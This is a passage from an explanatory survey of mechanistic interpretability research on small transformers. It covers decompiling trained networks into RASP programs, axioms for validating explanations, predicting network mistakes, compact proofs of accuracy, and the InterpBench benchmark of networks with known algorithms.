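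They count the result as a success if the program and the network agree on at least 90% of test inputs. To agree on an input, the two must make the same prediction at every position that counted in training.

For finding the most frequent character in a string, the 56-line and the 16-million-line program both shrank to three lines, which average all the tokens equally and choose the most common one. A program for copying lists that have no repeated tokens first labels each position with the token before it. It then finds the position labeled with the token it has just written and outputs the token there. In the list 14, 23, 6, 9, for example, it writes 6 after 23 because the position of 6 is labeled 23.

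One of the less obvious programs comes from a network that had to track brackets nested at most four deep. The program averages over the input, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that starts the sequence. These shares are counts divided by the input's length, so the program can't get the nesting depth from them directly. But the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share equals that of a single bracket and can serve as the unit. The program allows another opening bracket only while the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the start marker's share.

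### Which networks have short programs

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. On eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one network also worked on the longer inputs, and the method found a short program for each. The method failed on the other three tasks: copying with repeated tokens, parity and binary addition. Networks also generalized to longer inputs on 14 of 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. The method succeeded on nine of these 14 and failed on the other five because making layer normalization linear changed the network's behaviour too much.

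These results suggest that networks that generalize to longer inputs tend to run simple programs. To test how reliable this link is, the researchers trained ten networks on each algorithmic task, varying only the random seed.

| Task | Worked on long inputs | Yielded a program |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 |
| Most frequent bit, three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 |
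| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Copying, no repeated token | 7 | 7 |
| Copying, no repeated pair of tokens | 10 | 7 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 |

Both columns add up to 56 of the 80 networks, but at least three networks generalized without yielding a program, and at least three others yielded a program without generalizing.

The test is also harder for networks that don't generalize, because the program has to match their answers at all lengths up to 150, including lengths where those answers may be erratic. So the researchers took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but did badly on the longest inputs, and compared them with programs only up to length 50. They could then decompile three of the six. The other three still had no short program, even for inputs they handled almost perfectly.

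A successful decompilation is much better evidence of what a transformer learned than a construction showing that a transformer could run some program, because it starts from weights that ordinary training produced. It still doesn't show that the program is the only correct description. Although the first translation is exact, the pruning and later replacements only have to preserve the outputs, and different amounts of pruning can produce different programs. But different seeds often led to similar programs. The ten networks for the most frequent character had seven different pruned graphs, but all ten produced the same program.

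Each of these networks was small, used GPT-2's position encoding and learned a single task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, though it might contain such programs for particular tasks.

### Checking the steps as well as the answers

A program can give the right answers by the wrong steps. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a set of axioms that an explanation should satisfy at every step. They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of components. One function reads the explanation's values off the activations, and another turns those values back into activations. This allows four tests:

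| | Do the intermediate values match? | Does the network's answer stay the same if the explanation takes over? |
|---|---|---|
| One component | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |
| Everything up to that component | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |

Each test has an error rate, the share of inputs on which it fails. The tests in the bottom row are necessary because errors can add up. If an explanation has ten components and each is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on as many as half.

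Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. The input is a logical formula such as "(A or B) and (B or not C)", and the network has to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes it true. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, so each had at most 32 possible assignments. The network was right 99.76% of the time.

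In their explanation, the first layer collects the two parts of each clause at one position, and the second layer tests the formula against the possible assignments. Only 34 of the second layer's 512 MLP neurons matter for this test. Each responds to formulas that are true under certain assignments, and one strongly active neuron is enough to make the network answer "satisfiable".

The paper describes these neurons in two ways. In the simple version, each neuron has a list of assignments and is active if any of them makes the formula true. In the more complicated version, a decision tree predicts each neuron's activity, so some assignments can suppress it.

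| Description of the neurons | Wrong about at least one neuron | Changes the network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |

The simple lists describe the neurons less accurately but preserve the network's answers better, probably because the answer depends only on whether any neuron is active, so naming the wrong neuron often makes no difference. If the lists together cover all 32 assignments, the rebuilt network solves every formula correctly and disagrees with the original only when the original is wrong, which is about 0.24% of the time. The low error rate may therefore show only that the explanation solves 2-SAT well.

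The replacement also worked well only with exaggerated activations. The researchers counted a neuron as active if its value was above 0.5, but set it to 2 when they wrote the explanation's values back into the network. Without this amplification, the answer changed on 24.9% of inputs for the decision trees and 13.5% for the simple lists.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested the trigonometric account of modular addition on the network that Nanda and colleagues had studied. The network's intermediate values are continuous, so the test needs a rule for when two values count as equal. When Palumbo and colleagues treated values as equal if they had the same effect on later steps, the account matched the network on every test input. When they instead compared values rounded to one decimal place, the step that computes the waves in a + b failed on essentially every input. The account therefore captures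 what affects the answer at that step, but not the exact values.

### Predicting the network's mistakes

All correct algorithms for a task give the same answers, but flawed ones can be wrong in different ways, so a model's mistake may fit one algorithm and rule out another.

Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023), in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, made predictions of this kind for small transformers that add 1 to a binary number. The usual method works from right to left, but the network wrote its answer from left to right, so it had to know from the start where the digits would begin to change. The researchers reconstructed this procedure:

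1. Work out how long the answer should be and find the last 0 in the input.
2. Copy every digit before that 0.
3. Write a 1, then fill the remaining places with 0s.

For 1011, the network copies the first 1, writes another 1 and adds two 0s, which gives 1100.

They identified the procedure by interfering with the network as it wrote. The network could still complete the rest of the answer after they changed digits it had already written. But when they changed the position code just before the point where copying should stop, it immediately wrote a 1 followed by 0s. So the network relied more on position than on the digits.

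This procedure cannot handle a number made up only of 1s, because there is no 0 to find. The right answer for 111 is 1000, which is one digit longer than the input. The network failed on every input of this type. In 91% of its failures, the answer was one 0 too short, such as 100 instead of 1000. According to the paper's summary, the reconstruction predicted 91% of failures, but in the detailed results, 91% is the share of failures that took this form.

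Such a specific mistake is informative. Suppose that under one account, a failing network has a 91% probability of writing 100, while under a rival, it is equally likely to write any of ten wrong answers, including 100. Seeing 100 then favours the first account by about nine to one. A right answer that both accounts predicted would favour neither.

The failures on numbers made up of 1s are weaker evidence on their own. There are only 17 such numbers between 1 and 131,072, the largest range used for training, so a network might do badly on them with almost any method. The missing 0 is stronger evidence, but any method that assumes the answer has as many digits as the input would also make the answer too short. Zhang and colleagues worked out why the network stops early partly by watching it fail, so that part of their account is an explanation after the fact.

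The reconstruction also doesn't apply to every network trained on the task. Networks trained with a lower learning rate followed the procedure less closely on long inputs and lacked the attention head associated with it.

Mistakes help distinguish between candidate algorithms only when those algorithms would produce different ones. For example, GPT-J tends to miss by exactly 10 when adding, which fits both accounts of how it adds. CodeLlama's mistakes about removed objects, however, count against the idea that it tracks each box separately.

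### Proving accuracy from an explanation

Testing a network on a sample of inputs estimates its accuracy, while a proof guarantees a minimum accuracy over all inputs. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input, which requires no understanding of the network but quickly becomes impractical. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of how a network works to find shorter proofs. A good explanation should let a proof skip most of the calculation and still guarantee high accuracy.

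The 151 transformers each had one attention head and no MLP, and had to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention.

The proofs use this explanation to simplify the network, then assume that everything the explanation leaves out takes the worst possible value. They vary in how much they simplify:

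| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Bound parts of the calculation separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the path around the head | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first. It works because attention averages the contributions of the numbers in a list. If the network is right on all the relevant simpler lists, such as 20, 12, 12, 5 and 20, 9, 9, 5, it must also be right on 20, 12, 9, 5.

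The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they use each part's worst case separately. Suppose two parts contribute 5 and 1 to the right answer's lead on one input, and 1 and 5 on another. The total is 6 on both inputs, but adding each part's minimum guarantees only 2.

A low guarantee is therefore weak evidence against an explanation. The path that bypasses the attention head contributes almost nothing to these networks' answers. Yet when Gross and colleagues simplified that path, a cruder bound on the resulting error lowered the guarantee from 63.3% to 0.0003%, even though the explanation of the network was the same.

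Still, the quality of the explanation affected the guarantee. The explanation treats the attention scores as varying in one main direction, from small numbers to large ones. In networks where this was closer to the truth, proofs of the same type and length gave higher guarantees.

The main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger networks is that small errors compound. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and the main direction in that product is about 620 times as strong as the next. But a proof that simplifies each matrix separately and assumes the errors combine in the worst way guarantees nothing useful. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. A network with dozens of layers has many more places for errors to compound.

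### Using proofs to compare explanations

Proofs can also help compare competing explanations of the same network. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two elements of a group, such as two permutations of five objects. These networks have one hidden layer and are not transformers. Each hidden neuron adds a number that depends on the first permutation, x, to a number that depends on the second, y, and applies ReLU to the sum.

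Earlier researchers had disagreed about how these networks work. Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that the networks compose matrices that represent the permutations. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the networks rely on cosets, which are families of related permutations.

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both explanations had missed. In networks trained on S5, it can involve five points evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions, and each permutation rearranges these points. There is at least one neuron for every ordered pair of points, p and q. If applying y and then x takes p to q, that neuron is inactive. Otherwise it may be active, and when it is, it lowers the scores of all permutations that take p to q. The correct answer's score is never lowered this way, because the neurons that would lower it are inactive.

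This structure makes a shorter proof possible. In an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, the right answer leads the best wrong answer by the same margin for every pair of permutations, so a program can calculate the margin once instead of for all 14,400 pairs. It then finds an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. For any pair where the margin is larger than this limit, the network must be right. By design, a false explanation can lower the accuracy the program guarantees but can't raise it above the network's true accuracy.

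For S5, this method was three times as fast as trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. When Wu and colleagues used only the earlier explanations, they could not get a useful guarantee with less work than trying every pair.

This is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete, at least for the 45%. It doesn't show that the earlier explanations were false, and Wu and colleagues present theirs as a step towards unifying them. A failure to find a proof may also reflect the searchers' skill, and the same team proposed the new explanation and wrote the proofs for all three. For the networks without a high guarantee, the explanation may be wrong, or right but with errors too large for the proof to handle.

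### Networks with known algorithms

Nobody knows for certain which algorithm a trained network runs, so there is no true answer to check any of these tests against. One solution is to build networks whose algorithm is known. The tool Tracr does this by compiling a RASP program into a transformer's weights, without any training. If an interpretability method can't recover the program from such a network, there is little reason to trust it on other networks.

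However, compiled networks are unusually easy to interpret. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of these networks' weights and activations are zero, and that the networks never store several features in overlapping directions. A method could succeed on compiled networks by exploiting these properties.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 more realistic transformers to run known algorithms. Of these, 85 learned algorithms taken from Tracr networks, and one learned a simplified version of the circuit for finding the indirect object. They assigned each step of the algorithm to particular attention heads or MLPs. During training, they swapped the activations of those components between inputs and rewarded the network for changing its answer as the algorithm would.

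This alone doesn't stop other components from interfering. Suppose one component computes 3x + 2, as the algorithm requires, while a second adds x and a third subtracts it. All three affect the output, but the extra terms cancel, so the network always gives the right answer and passes every swap of the first component. To prevent this, the researchers also swapped the activations of components with no assigned step and penalized any change in the answer. They trained the 16 main networks until each passed both types of swap on every validation input.

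They then used these 16 networks to compare automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections that have little effect on the output, clearly did better than the version of subnetwork probing that selects whole components. Earlier comparisons were much less conclusive, partly because they relied on circuits that people had identified by hand.

Success on such a benchmark shows that a method can find an algorithm that was deliberately placed in particular components. A naturally trained network may spread each step over many components, combine several procedures (as language models seem to do for addition), or have no short program. Even after a method finds the right components, someone still has to work out what they compute.

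We know these networks' algorithms only through interchange interventions, and the limits of that test are why a benchmark is desirable. The test is stricter here because the researchers fixed the role of each whole component before training, instead of fitting a flexible alignment map afterwards. But they checked the networks only on inputs from the task, so components with no assigned step could still affect the answer on other inputs.
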